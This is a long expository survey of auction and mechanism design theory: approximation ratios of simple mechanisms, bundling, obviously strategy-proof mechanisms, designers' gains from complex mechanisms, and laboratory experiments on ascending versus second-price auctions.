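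A seller who has to treat everyone alike can lose more. Suppose a dealer will certainly pay $100 for a painting, while the chance that a collector will pay at least x dollars is 100/x, for any x above 100. The seller can ask the collector for $10,000 and, in the 99% of cases where the collector refuses, sell to the dealer for $100. She then earns $199 on average. If she has to offer both the same price, she earns at most $100 on average. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (2015) proved that with any number of bidders a single price earns at least 37% of the optimum, again for independent values and regular distributions. *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2018) raised this to 38% and showed that no higher figure is possible.

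Personalised posted prices secure at least half of the optimum. The argument uses the prophet inequality, a result about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or forgo each on the spot. The prizes are independent, and she knows how the value of each is distributed. If the best prize is worth M on average, the prophet inequality holds that she can secure at least M/2 on average. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that she can do so by taking the first prize that reaches a suitable threshold. One such threshold is M/2.

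To see why, let s be the chance that some prize reaches T. The gambler then collects at least T, which contributes s × T to her expected winnings. She also collects whatever her prize is worth above T. The excesses of all the prizes over T add up to at least M − T = T on average, and when any given prize comes up, the chance that she is still free to take it is at least 1 − s. The excess therefore contributes at least (1 − s) × T, and the total is at least T.

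If the prizes are bidders' values, taking the first prize above T is the same as posting a price of T. A single price equal to half the average highest value therefore guarantees at least half of the best possible value, whatever order the bidders arrive in. In the two-bidder example, this price is half of 2/3, or 1/3, which is also the best single price. The theorem guarantees a value of at least 1/3, and the price produces 16/27.

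The same argument works for revenue if virtual values replace values. Jin and Lu (2026) give the proof in *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, setting each bidder's price at the value where her virtual value reaches half the optimal revenue. The example of the dealer and the collector shows that no guarantee above half is possible. If the dealer arrives first, the seller can either sell to him for $100 or turn him away and earn $100 on average from the collector, but not both. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (2026) explains how a seller who knows the order can beat the guarantee in most cases by working backwards from the last bidder. With values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. The last bidder's price is 0.5, where the virtual value is zero, and it earns 0.25 on average. The first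 bidder's price is 0.625, where the virtual value equals 0.25.

Another way to measure the revenue lost to simplicity is to count the extra bidders needed to make up for it. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that, when bidders' values are drawn independently from one regular distribution, a second-price auction with no reserve and one additional bidder earns at least as much as the optimal auction without that bidder. In the two-bidder example, adding a third bidder raises the revenue of the no-reserve auction to 0.5, above the optimal 0.417 for two. A seller may therefore gain more from advertising the sale than from studying her customers. Posted prices have no such guarantee, because according to *The Competition Complexity of Prophet Secretary* (2024), no fixed number of extra bidders is enough for sequential sales to match the optimal auction exactly for every distribution.

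Sellers can also move gradually from simple to optimal auctions. Roughgarden and Jamie Morgenstern studied auctions that give each bidder several reserve prices. A bidder with reserves of 5, 7 and 9 who bids 8 clears two of them and is at level 2. The item goes to the bidder at the highest level, with ties going to the higher bid. If values lie between 0 and 1, the number of levels needed to come within ε of the optimal revenue is proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the number of bidders.

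### Selling several items

The optimal way to sell several items to a single buyer can be a menu of infinitely many lotteries, each giving her some chance of getting each item at a set price. This is true even if her values for the items are independent and her value for a set is the sum of her values for the items in it. A seller could instead price each item separately or set one price for the whole bundle.

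Either of these can give up much of the possible revenue. Suppose a buyer values each of 100 songs at between $0 and $1. Selling them separately at 50 cents each earns $25 on average. Her total value is much more predictable than her value for any one song, so selling them all together for about $44 earns around $43. Bundling does badly when a few items are occasionally worth a great deal. Suppose one item is always worth $1, another has a one in a thousand chance of being worth $1,000, and a third has a one in a million chance of being worth $1 million. The last two are otherwise worthless. Selling the items separately earns $3 on average, while selling them as a bundle earns barely more than $1 at any price.

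Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014) that, if the buyer's values are independent, the better of selling the items separately and selling them as one bundle always earns at least one sixth of the optimal revenue. Will Ma and David Simchi-Levi raised this guarantee to 19% a year later. It stayed there until 2026, when AI agents run by a group at Google derived a guarantee of 28% on their own. Huang reached 38% in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026). Giannakopoulos and Hahn reached 40% in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026), and constructed a case in which neither method earns more than 46% of the optimum.

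Stronger assumptions give better guarantees. For two items with independent values from the same distribution, Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that separate prices earn at least 78% of the optimum. If every item's distribution is regular, Huang shows that a single bundle price earns at least half. He also proves that, under the same assumption, adding one bidder lets a second-price auction of the bundle with no reserve match the best one-buyer menu, for any number of items.

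For a buyer who wants only one of several items, Jin and Lu raised the guarantee for separate item prices from a quarter to a third. Their method treats the items as separate bidders competing with each other.

OSP mechanisms with several bidders do worse. Shiri Ron proved in 2024 that, with m items and n bidders, deterministic ones cannot guarantee more than 1/min(m, n) of the best possible value. An ascending auction for the whole set already achieves this guarantee. If ten bidders each value a different item at $10, it gives everything to one of them and produces $10 of a possible $100. When the first bidder has to answer a question, the mechanism has no information about anyone else, and any mechanism with a better guarantee leaves her without an obviously dominant strategy.

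Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, get around this by learning prices from a random sample of bidders. In the simplest case, a bidder's value for a set is the sum of her values for its items. A coin toss puts each bidder in the sample or the market. Bidders in the sample report their values and receive nothing, so they have no reason to lie. Each item's price is the highest value reported for it, and bidders in the market buy what they like at those prices. An item goes to the bidder who values it most whenever she is in the market and the runner-up is in the sample, which happens with probability 1/4. The mechanism therefore secures at least a quarter of the best possible total value in expectation.

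For bidders who each want one item, Ron and Schoepflin guarantee 37% of the best value. For identical units, where each bidder needs a particular number of them or none, they guarantee only 1/400, which is of interest mainly because it does not shrink as the auction grows. They also prove that, in the first two settings, no OSP mechanism can guarantee more than 87.5%, even with randomisation, if no one loses by taking part and the organiser pays nobody. Strategy-proof mechanisms achieve 100%.

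### OSP mechanisms as greedy algorithms

For yes-or-no allocations with money, every OSP mechanism works like a greedy algorithm, which builds its solution one irrevocable decision at a time. Suppose a bidder's value is either $20 or $40 and the mechanism asks which. Suppose she might still win at a price b after answering $20, and might still lose after answering $40, receiving a payment a (which may be zero). If her value is $40, honesty is obviously dominant only if a ≥ 40 − b. If her value is $20, honesty is obviously dominant only if 20 − b ≥ a. Both conditions cannot hold, because 40 − b is greater than 20 − b.

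So each question that matters must either reject bidders with low values for certain or accept bidders with high values for certain. Rejecting the lowest values first is a reverse greedy algorithm, which corresponds to an ascending auction. Accepting the highest values first is a forward greedy algorithm, which corresponds to a price that falls until someone buys. A mechanism may reject some bidders and accept others, and may choose whom to ask next based on the answers so far. In *Two-way Greedy* (2020), Ferraioli, Ventre and Paolo Penna proved that OSP mechanisms for these problems are exactly such two-way greedy algorithms.

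A designer can then use what computer scientists know about greedy algorithms. Suppose a hall's owner can rent it to one client for the whole day, or to one client for the morning and another for the afternoon. If the all-day client would pay $31 and the other two $30 each, a greedy algorithm accepts the all-day client and produces $31 of a possible $60. In this example it always produces at least half of the maximum, because any selection with no room for another client has either one or two members. In problems where all such selections are the same size, including the sale of a single item, the greedy result is optimal.

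Combining falling and rising prices also helps in more complex problems. *New Constructions of Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2023) studies how to divide identical jobs among n machines whose owners privately know their speeds. With three possible speeds, the best OSP mechanisms take at most about √n times as long as necessary to finish the jobs. They use a falling price to find the slow machines and then a rising one to find the fastest. Mechanisms that use only one direction can take n times as long as necessary, which for 100 machines is a factor of 100 instead of about 10.

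### When participants cannot plan far enough

Ferraioli and Ventre asked how much of this still holds under k-step OSP, which limits how many of her own later moves a participant can plan and, in these problems, how many questions she can face. With ten possible values per participant, reverse greedy achieves its usual guarantee when participants can plan at least three moves ahead, while forward greedy needs seven if there are at least ten participants. If they can plan fewer than three moves ahead, no k-step OSP mechanism can guarantee any positive share of the best value.

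Reverse greedy needs less foresight because the auctioneer can reject a bidder once she knows that one rival has a value at least as high, whereas to accept a bidder she has to know that nobody has a higher value. In an ascending auction, she can therefore let bidders leapfrog each other. Once Ann has said that her value is above the lowest level, Bob can safely drop out at either of the lowest two levels, so the auctioneer combines two questions to him into one. She then does the same for Ann. In a descending auction, she can rarely combine questions, because some other bidder may still have a higher value.

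The guarantee collapses because the proof allows values that are extremely far apart, such as $1, $1,000, $1 million and so on for ten levels. If the auctioneer runs out of questions before she can tell two neighbouring levels apart, she may sell to the $1,000 bidder instead of the $1 million bidder. When the values are close together, even picking the winner arbitrarily loses little value. Ferraioli and Ventre suggest that mechanisms with little foresight might do better when values fall into a few clusters.

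### Restricting what participants may say

Designers also simplify mechanisms by allowing fewer kinds of bid, which can remove bad equilibria. In an example from search advertising, three advertisers compete for two slots, and the winner of each slot pays the next-highest bid for it.

| Advertiser | Value of the top slot | Value of the second slot |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | $5 |
| Bob | $8 | $4 |
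| Carol | $4 | $2 |

Suppose each advertiser can bid separately on each slot. Ann might bid $10 on the top slot only, Bob $4 on the second slot only, and Carol nothing. Nobody can gain by changing bids, and both winners pay zero. Now suppose each advertiser instead makes one bid for the top slot, and half of it counts as her bid for the second. To keep Carol out of the second slot, Bob needs a bid that counts as at least $2 there. That bid counts as at least $4 on the top slot, so Ann has to pay at least $4.

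Paul Milgrom used results of this kind to argue that simplification need not give anything up. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* qualifies his argument. Both the zero-revenue equilibrium and the higher-revenue one that replaces it depend on advertisers knowing each other's values. Restricting bids also does not always prevent low revenue. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price rule to several items, every restriction that keeps the usual outcome as an equilibrium also leaves another equilibrium with arbitrarily less revenue.

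The VCG mechanism asks each bidder for a value for every package of items. This becomes impossible with many different items, since twenty already form more than a million packages. A simpler option is to sell each item in its own first-price auction, all at the same time. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen report that this secures at least half of the best possible value in equilibrium if values are independent across bidders and no items are complements, meaning that a set is never worth more than the sum of its items' separate values. When items are complements, there is no guarantee. A phone company that needs licences covering all of California may pay for a few of them and fail to get the rest.

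Other simple auctions cannot improve on this. Roughgarden proved that if the number of bids allowed per bidder grows only polynomially with the number of items, no auction can guarantee more than half of the maximum value when there are no complements, or any fixed share of it when there are. Complements therefore give a designer a strong reason to accept package bids, despite the complexity.

But package bids can also produce bad equilibria. In an example from *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), with dollar amounts added, each of ten small bidders values a different item at $10, and one large bidder values the full set at $10. Winners pay what they bid. If the large bidder bids $10 for the set and the others bid nothing, no small bidder can profitably outbid her alone, so the auction produces $10 of value out of a possible $100.

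### What worst-case ratios leave out

A 50% guarantee describes the worst case its assumptions allow, and most cases are far better. In the two-bidder example, a single price secured 89% of the value, while the theorem guarantees half. If a buyer's values for two items are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal menu earns 0.549, separate prices earn 0.5 and one bundle price earns 0.544. Both simple methods therefore earn more than 90% of the optimum, while the general guarantee for the better of the two is 40%.

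Ranking mechanisms by their guarantees can also mislead, because one with a 60% guarantee may do worse than one with a 50% guarantee on the values a seller actually faces. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen advise against reading the percentages literally. They see them as a way to find useful design features and to learn when requiring simplicity gives up little value. They add that the optimal benchmark is often unachievable in practice. An organiser with hundreds of items cannot run the VCG mechanism, so she could not have obtained the value she loses relative to it.

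Most of these ratios also assume that participants play both mechanisms perfectly, which favours the complicated one. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* gives a guarantee that allows for mistakes. If every bidder in a first-price auction earns at least 90% of what her best possible bid would have earned against the others' bids, the auction produces at least 90% of the best possible value. The result covers bidders who don't randomise their bids, but not someone who misunderstands the rules so badly that she misses out on most of what she could have gained.

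## Theory: when a designer gains from a mechanism that participants cannot solve

Approximation guarantees usually compare a simple mechanism with a complicated one that everyone plays perfectly. Li and Dworczak instead consider participants who cannot work out what to do in the complicated one, so the designer cannot predict their choices. A designer who cares only about results may still do better with the complicated mechanism than with a simple one, even if confused participants always choose whatever is worst for her.

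### Sophistication as a partial ranking

In Li and Dworczak's framework, each type of each participant has a partial order over her strategies. She ranks one strategy above another if she can recognise it as better, and leaves the pair unranked if she cannot tell. A strategy is undominated if she recognises no other as better. The framework assumes only that she plays one of her undominated strategies.

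A participant is more sophisticated the more strategies she can rank. If she has no idea what to do, she ranks none and might choose any of them. If she can foresee everyone else's choices, she ranks them all. A participant who cannot reason case by case ranks one strategy above another only if it is obviously dominant, meaning that its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the other's best from the point where the two first differ. The ranking can also reflect limits on a participant's computing power or the way the designer words the rules.

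A mechanism is simple if every type has only one undominated strategy, apart from strategies between which she is indifferent, and complex otherwise. The simple mechanisms are the obviously strategy-proof (OSP) ones for people who rely on obvious dominance, and the strategy-proof ones for people who can apply ordinary dominance.

A simple mechanism gives the designer a single expected payoff, while a complex one gives her a range that depends on what confused participants do. A complex mechanism strongly dominates a simple one if the lowest payoff in its range is higher than the simple mechanism's payoff. It weakly dominates if its lowest payoff is at least as high as the simple mechanism's and its highest payoff is higher.

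### A trading platform

Suppose a platform matches two traders, Ann and Bob, either of whom may buy or sell one unit of an asset. The operator wants to maximise profit and cannot hold the asset, so one trader can sell only if the other buys. The asset is worth $0 or $20 to Ann and $10 or $30 to Bob, which are Li and Dworczak's amounts multiplied by 30.

In the best OSP mechanism, the operator first offers Ann $0 for the asset. If she accepts, Bob buys it for $10. If she refuses, the operator offers Bob $10, and if he accepts, Ann buys it for $20. If both refuse, there is no trade. The operator keeps $10 from each trade.

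This mechanism misses a trade when Ann's value is $20 and Bob's is $30. The operator could capture it by offering Ann $20 and charging Bob $30 once both have refused. But if Ann's value is $0, she gains $0 by accepting the first offer and might now gain $20 by refusing it, so accepting is no longer obviously dominant.

Li and Dworczak's complex mechanism includes the last offer anyway. Both types of Bob still have obviously dominant strategies, and so does Ann if her value is $20. If her value is $0, she is confused, because by refusing the first offer she loses $20 if Bob then sells to her and gains $20 if he refuses and she sells to him.

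| Ann's value | Bob's value | Probability | Best OSP mechanism | Complex, if a $0 Ann accepts the first offer | Complex, if a $0 Ann refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | 2/5 | Ann sells | Ann sells | Bob sells |
| $0 | $30 | 1/10 | Ann sells | Ann sells | Ann sells |
| $20 | $10 | 1/10 | Bob sells | Bob sells | Bob sells |
| $20 | $30 | 2/5 | no trade | Ann sells | Ann sells |
| Operator's average profit | | | $6 | $10 | $10 |
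| Average value created by trade | | | $8 | $12 | $4 |

Whatever Ann does, a trade takes place and the operator earns $10, compared with an average of $6 under the best OSP mechanism (1/3 and 1/5 in the original units). In a 2020 version of the paper, Li and Dworczak calculate that the best strategy-proof mechanism earns 4/15, or $8 here. The complex mechanism earns more than that too, because a $0 Ann who can reason case by case still has no dominant strategy. More generally, if participants are more sophisticated than the designer assumed, they rule out more strategies, so the designer's lowest possible payoff cannot fall.

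The last row of the table shows where the extra profit comes from. If a $0 Ann accepts the first offer, the operator's additional $4 comes from trades that would not otherwise have happened, and neither trader is worse off than before. If she refuses it, the asset often moves from Bob, who values it at $10, to Ann, who values it at $0. The value created by trade then falls from $8 to $4, and the operator still earns $10 because the traders together lose $6 on average. A $0 Ann who refuses loses $12 on average.

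The first offer also gets Ann to take part. Without it, a $0 Ann would follow the same strategy as a $20 Ann, which sometimes costs her $20, so she would have reason to stay out. The first offer gives her a safe strategy that is at least as good as staying out, but in her confusion she may not use it.

### Types that a designer can afford to confuse

A simple mechanism must not confuse any type of any participant, and accommodating one type can force the designer to change the outcomes for everyone else. On the platform, the possibility that Ann's value is $0 prevents a trade when her value is $20 and Bob's is $30.

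Li and Dworczak define a property of settings in which a designer never gains from a mechanism that participants cannot solve. A setting accommodates additional types if, for any mechanism that is simple when one type is left out, there is another that is simple for all types and gives the same outcomes when the omitted type is absent. They prove that if a setting lacks this property, some complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one for at least one objective. The proof uses an objective that ignores what happens when the omitted type is present, so the designer can run the mechanism that suits the others and accept whatever that type does. The same reasoning works for a designer who cares about every type if the omitted type is rare enough.

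Voting is an example, because the median rule is strategy-proof if all voters have single-peaked preferences but not if they may have any ranking. Suppose colleagues vote on the office temperature, and one in a thousand likes 18 or 25 degrees but hates anything in between. This colleague's best report under the median rule depends on what the others want, so a designer who insists on simplicity for everyone cannot use this rule. A designer who drops this requirement can use it if she prefers its results to those of the simple alternatives, but she must accept that she cannot predict how this colleague will vote.

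A complex mechanism can also benefit the participants. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between a hike, a film and a concert, and every ranking is equally likely. Each gets 1 from a first choice, 1/2 from a second and 0 from a third. The designer scores an outcome 0, 0.8 or 1 when the worse-off person gets 0, 1/2 or 1. The best OSP mechanism lets one of them decide, and its average score is 0.6.

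In the alternative, Ann can choose the hike, choose the film, or let Bob pick between the hike and the concert. If she ranks the concert first and the hike second, she should let Bob pick, because at worst she gets her second choice. If she ranks the concert first and the film second, she is confused, because choosing the film guarantees her second choice, while letting Bob pick gives her either her first or her last. The average score is 0.622 if the confused Ann lets Bob pick and 0.633 if she chooses the film, so the complex mechanism is better either way. The gain is small and depends on the designer's dislike of unequal outcomes. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, it disappears when the confused Ann chooses the film.

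### When no complex mechanism is sure to do better

In a simple mechanism, no type may prefer another type's strategy to her own. Consider an easier problem in which the designer only has to stop each type from wanting to imitate one other type linked to her, where following the links from any type eventually leads to the same final type. The designer can do at least as well in this problem as with the best simple mechanism. Li and Dworczak prove that if the designer can do no better, no complex mechanism strongly dominates that simple one.

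To see why, take any finite complex mechanism and pick one of the final type's undominated strategies. Give each type linked to her the same strategy if it is undominated for that type, and otherwise an undominated strategy that the type recognises as better. Continue along the links until every type has a strategy. No type then wants to imitate the type she is linked to, so the designer earns no more than the easier problem allows. Participants might resolve their confusion in this way, so the bottom of the complex mechanism's range cannot be higher than that.

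The condition holds for the sale of a single item when bidders' values are independent and regularly distributed. A $40 bidder must not want to act like a $39 bidder, who must not want to act like a $38 bidder, and so on. The need to prevent these imitations determines the highest possible revenue, and an ascending auction with a suitable starting price earns it if the bidders' values come from the same distribution. A complex auction cannot guarantee higher average revenue, provided each bidder has at least one undominated strategy that she recognises as better than staying out. On the trading platform, either trader may turn out to be the buyer, so the designer cannot tell in advance which imitations matter most.

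The argument builds on Takuro Yamashita's *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, which gives an upper limit on what a designer can guarantee by assuming only that participants avoid dominated strategies.

### Jump bids

A seller who allows jump bids in an ascending auction gets a complex auction that never earns less than the original and sometimes earns more. Jump bids let a bidder raise the price immediately to any higher amount.

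Suppose the price is $10 and a bidder with a value of $40 jumps to $30. If her strongest rival would have left at $20, she pays $30 instead of $20. If the rival would have stayed until $35, the jump makes no difference. A bidder who reasons case by case sees that a jump can only raise the price she pays. A bidder who cannot reason this way compares the best result of jumping, a gain of $10, with the worst result of staying in as usual, a gain of $0, so she cannot rule out the jump. She can still recognise that jumping above $40 is a mistake.

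For the seller, the auction with jump bids therefore weakly dominates the ordinary one. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the seller gains only because the winner pays more. A seller who expects confused bidders never to jump has no reason to allow jump bids. Li and Dworczak suggest comparing the two auctions in laboratory experiments.

Li and Dworczak also show that similar additions improve on the best OSP mechanism in many other settings where the designer wants revenue. In the most extreme case, she offers a participant a bet that pays $1 million if a coin lands heads and costs $1 million if it lands tails, using a coin that almost always lands tails. Obvious dominance treats the coin like an opponent, so the participant cannot rule out the bet. Li and Dworczak concede that the bet may seem unlikely to work in practice and present it as proof that gains are possible.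 The example also shows that some of the gains depend on assuming people understand less than they probably do.

A posted price for a single buyer is harder to improve on. If one price is uniquely best for the seller, and the buyer recognises that each of her undominated strategies is at least as good as staying out, then any complex alternative that sometimes earns more must also sometimes earn less.

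The designer's gain need not come at participants' expense. When one seller trades with one buyer, a price cap weakly dominates a posted price at the same level for a designer who wants to maximise the traders' joint gain. The seller may not know whether to charge less than the cap, but a lower price can only add sales.

### Implementation in undominated strategies

Economists had studied complex mechanisms before, for participants who avoid dominated strategies in the ordinary sense, an approach called implementation in undominated strategies. *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation* (Carroll, 2014) describes it as a possible middle ground between strategy-proofness, which permits few mechanisms, and equilibrium, which requires strong assumptions about participants' beliefs.

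Matthew Jackson proved in 1992 that a designer can implement almost any choice rule in undominated strategies if the mechanism can have infinitely many strategies. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* (Sen 2021) gives Jackson's example of a rule that always picks whichever of two options a participant likes less. The mechanism offers the participant endless lists of strategies, each worse than the next, so none of them is best. With finitely many strategies, the designer can implement a rule that names one outcome for each combination of types only if the rule is strategy-proof.

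A designer can gain from a finite complex mechanism only if she accepts more than one possible outcome for the same types. Mukherjee, Muto and Sen (2024), in *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design, public good provision and matching*, show that a seller who does so can earn more revenue than from a second-price auction with a reserve price. In their construction, the highest bidder pays either the price from that auction or her full value. They also show that in matching, a designer can allow all stable matches instead of only the one that is best for the applicants, which helps if she also cares about the other side of the market.

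Xiong (2025), in *Börgers's Open Question Resolved*, finds less room for the designer to gain when participants rule out only strategies that some other strategy beats whatever the other participants do. If participants have strict preferences and could all share any given ranking, a finite mechanism that leads to a single outcome for each combination of preferences must be dictatorial, even if it uses lotteries. With three or more options, non-dictatorial rules become possible if participants also work out which strategies the others will discard, and repeat this reasoning.

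Finding the best complex mechanism is difficult because there is no revelation principle to narrow the search. A designer cannot just delete strategies that nobody uses, because participants may need an unused strategy to recognise another one as a mistake. Carroll constructs cases with two participants, each with two possible types, in which implementing a rule requires arbitrarily many strategies.

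### Participants who stay away or do not return

Confused people may decide not to take part. Li and Dworczak consider two participation conditions. Under the first, a participant joins if she recognises at least one undominated strategy as better than staying out, even if other undominated strategies might lose her money. Under the second, she must recognise every undominated strategy as better, which suits situations where she can walk away at any time. The complex trading mechanism meets only the first condition. Under the second, no complex mechanism strongly dominates the best OSP one on this platform. The operator's guaranteed gain therefore depends on Ann agreeing to take part before she has chosen a strategy.

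The 2020 version notes that the analysis leaves out any extra mental effort or expense of taking part in a complex mechanism. Ann's safe strategy on the platform earns her almost nothing, so a little extra effort or expense could keep her away. If the operator had to compensate the traders for the extra effort, the advantage would disappear once the compensation exceeded $4 per meeting.

The model also covers only one encounter. If Ann returns and has learned to accept the first offer when her value is $0, the operator still earns $10. If bidders learn not to jump, the seller's revenue falls back to that of the ordinary ascending auction, but no lower. The greater risk to the operator is that traders who lose $20 stop trusting the platform. The complex mechanism earns $10 per meeting and the simple one $6, so the complex one remains more profitable only if it keeps more than 60% of the meetings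 the simple one would have had.

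## Laboratory evidence from auctions

In a real auction, an observer can rarely tell whether a bid is honest, because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to her. Experimenters get around this by setting the values themselves, which economists call inducing them. Each subject bids for a virtual prize and learns privately how much cash it would bring her, say $40. If she wins at a price of $30, she earns $10. The experimenter therefore knows that a bid of $50 is $10 above her value.

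The experimenter sees less in an ascending auction than in a second-price auction, because bidding stops when the last rival leaves and the winner never reveals how high she would have bid. Many studies therefore look at the closing price, which in both auctions is the second-highest value if everyone bids honestly.

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, used induced values to compare ascending and second-price auctions. Each subject played one format 30 times, with new values each time. According to Li, the price matched the second-highest value in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the second-price auctions, and 30 rounds of practice did not close the gap. Prices in the second-price auctions stayed too high. They attributed the overbidding to an "illusion that it improves the probability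 of winning with no real cost", since a winner pays only the second-highest bid. They attributed the ascending auction's better results to the information that bidders receive while the price rises.

The experiment was small. Li notes that only two groups played each format, and that repeated auctions among the same people are not independent observations. But other experiments have found the same pattern. For example, Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions*, found overbidding in second-price auctions when subjects' values were independent.

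### A larger comparison

In 2015, Li repeated the comparison with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ascending auctions and half played second-price auctions. Each subject's value was the sum of a shared amount between $10 and $110, which was the same for her whole group, and a private amount between $0 and $20. She knew the total but not the two parts. The shared amount kept values within a group close together, so even a subject with a very low or very high value had a reason to bid carefully.

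After ten rounds, each group moved to a less familiar version of its format. In the ascending version, once only one bidder was left, the price rose by a further random amount X, between $0 and $3, and she won only if she stayed in until it stopped. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only if she beat the next bid by more than X, and she paid that bid plus X. Honest bidding is dominant in both versions, and obviously dominant in the ascending one. Li added these auctions because people may already have known ordinary ascending auctions.

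| Auctions | Rounds | Average price error, sealed bids | Average price error, ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With random X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With random X | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

The error is the distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. In the standard auctions, the ascending format was 31 percentage points more likely than the second-price format to close within $2 of the price that honest bidding would have produced. With the random X, the difference was 28 points. If everyone had bid honestly, the winner of a standard auction would have earned about $4 on average, which is less than the second-price error even in the later rounds.

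These errors measure prices, not who won, and if everyone overbids by the same amount, the price rises but the winner stays the same. The table is therefore better evidence that people misunderstand second-price auctions than that this misunderstanding wastes value.

Several theories of limited reasoning cannot explain the gap. Some assume that people misjudge how others think, but a dominant strategy is best whatever others do, so these theories predict honest bidding in both formats. Li also simulated a standard model in which people make a mistake less often the more money it loses them. The simulations predicted larger errors in the ascending auction, the opposite of what happened.

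### Taking the ascending auction apart

An ascending auction differs from a second-price auction in several ways besides being OSP. In an ascending auction, bidders watch the price rise, act while it rises, and usually see how many rivals remain. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated Li's experiment in Berlin with his random draws and translated instructions, and added three formats that fall between the second-price and ascending auctions.

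| Format | How subjects bid | What they watch | OSP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | sealed bids | no clock | no |
| Replay, exits hidden | sealed bids | a price clock that plays out the bids | no |
| Replay, exits shown | sealed bids | the same clock and the number of bidders left | no |
| Live clock, exits hidden | leave as the price rises | the clock | yes |
| Ascending auction | leave as the price rises | the clock and the number of bidders left | yes |

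In the replay formats, the computer treats each sealed bid as an automatic exit price, and subjects can only watch. A replay doesn't change the incentives, so OSP predicts that it won't help. In an ordinary ascending auction, a bidder can react to a rival's exit, which she cannot do in a second-price auction, so the two games differ slightly even apart from whether honesty is obvious. The live clock with hidden exits removes this difference.

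Between 66 and 72 students played each format. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch measured how far losing bids were from the bidders' values. They split the total improvement from the second-price auction to the ascending auction into three steps, and calculated each step's share from the rounds after the first three.

| Step | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Replay the sealed bids on a clock | about 50% |
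| Let subjects bid live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Show subjects when rivals leave | almost 40% |

Only the middle step makes the auction OSP, and it contributed the least. The other two steps should not matter to a bidder who knows her own value and reasons correctly.

The shares depend on the order of the steps. If the replay shows exits before subjects start bidding live, the exits account for 25% of the improvement and live bidding for about another quarter. Live bidding and visible exits therefore seem to work better together. Seeing exits made a significant difference only to subjects who were still bidding, and live bidding helped more when subjects could see exits.

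The 12% figure is also less precise than it looks. Each format had only three sessions, and subjects met new opponents each round, so everyone in a session could influence everyone else. Such a small sample could easily fail to show a modest benefit from live bidding. The 50% for the replay is harder to dismiss, because it should have been zero if only OSP mattered.

The replay also changed the kind of mistake people made. In the second-price auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, while the figure stayed below 20% in every other format. By the tenth round, overbidding was three times as common as underbidding in the second-price auction, but with a replay and hidden exits, underbidding was about twice as common as overbidding.

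### Obvious dominance, neighbouring bids or feedback

OSP did best in the first round, when the average bid was €12 to €15 away from the bidder's value in the three sealed formats and €6 to €10 away in the two live ones, mostly because people bid too low. Subjects had not yet seen a replay, so it cannot have helped them, but by the second round the replay formats had matched the live clocks' first-round results. Subjects may also have known ascending auctions from elsewhere. In the unfamiliar auctions with a random X, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found no advantage for the OSP formats even at the start, although their subjects had already played ten standard auctions. Li's subjects had the same practice and still did better on the ascending clock.

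Zhang proposes that the clock helps because it draws attention to comparisons between neighbouring bids, on which his local improvement criterion depends. A live clock prompts bidders to make this comparison at every price, while a replay only shows them the same prices. His account explains why the replay still helps, and why its effect appears about one round late, since subjects see the clock only after they have bid. It doesn't explain the effect of visible exits, which Zhang attributes to learning.

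Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch put more weight on learning, arguing that people do not look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it from feedback. Zhang accepts that the replay cannot show which explanation is right, because it both shows people the prices in order and gives them feedback. However, subjects in every format saw a summary of all the bids and the winner's profit after each round. Those in the second-price auction had the same information as those who watched a replay, but they learned to overbid. So if the replay works through learning, it does so because of how it presents the results, which makes the two explanations similar.

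A statistical model of the Berlin bids suggests that subjects in the second-price auction weighed all possible bids at once, while subjects in every format with a clock, including the replays, went through the prices from the bottom up and decided at each one whether to continue. In all formats, subjects understood fairly well that bidding too low was a mistake, but not that bidding too high was. Such a bidder tends to overbid if she weighs all bids at once, but if she works upwards, she has many chances to stop too early before she can reach a price above her value.

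The same model suggests that the live clock did not teach people to account for the price already reached. Suppose a bidder with a value of $40 considers staying in at $45, and the highest rival bid is exactly $45 in 2% of auctions and at least $45 in 10%. Before the auction, staying in at $45 costs her 2% of $5, or 10 cents on average. Once the price has reached $45, she has a 20% chance of winning there and losing $5, so staying in costs her $1 on average. Even on the live clocks, subjects who had gone past their values behaved as if the cost were still the smaller amount.

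Visible exits seem to have helped subjects in the ascending auction, who bid closer to their values if a rival in the previous round had left within €2 of their own value. The same experience made no significant difference in any other format. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, and they know of no theory that predicts it.

### Changing the price of a mistake

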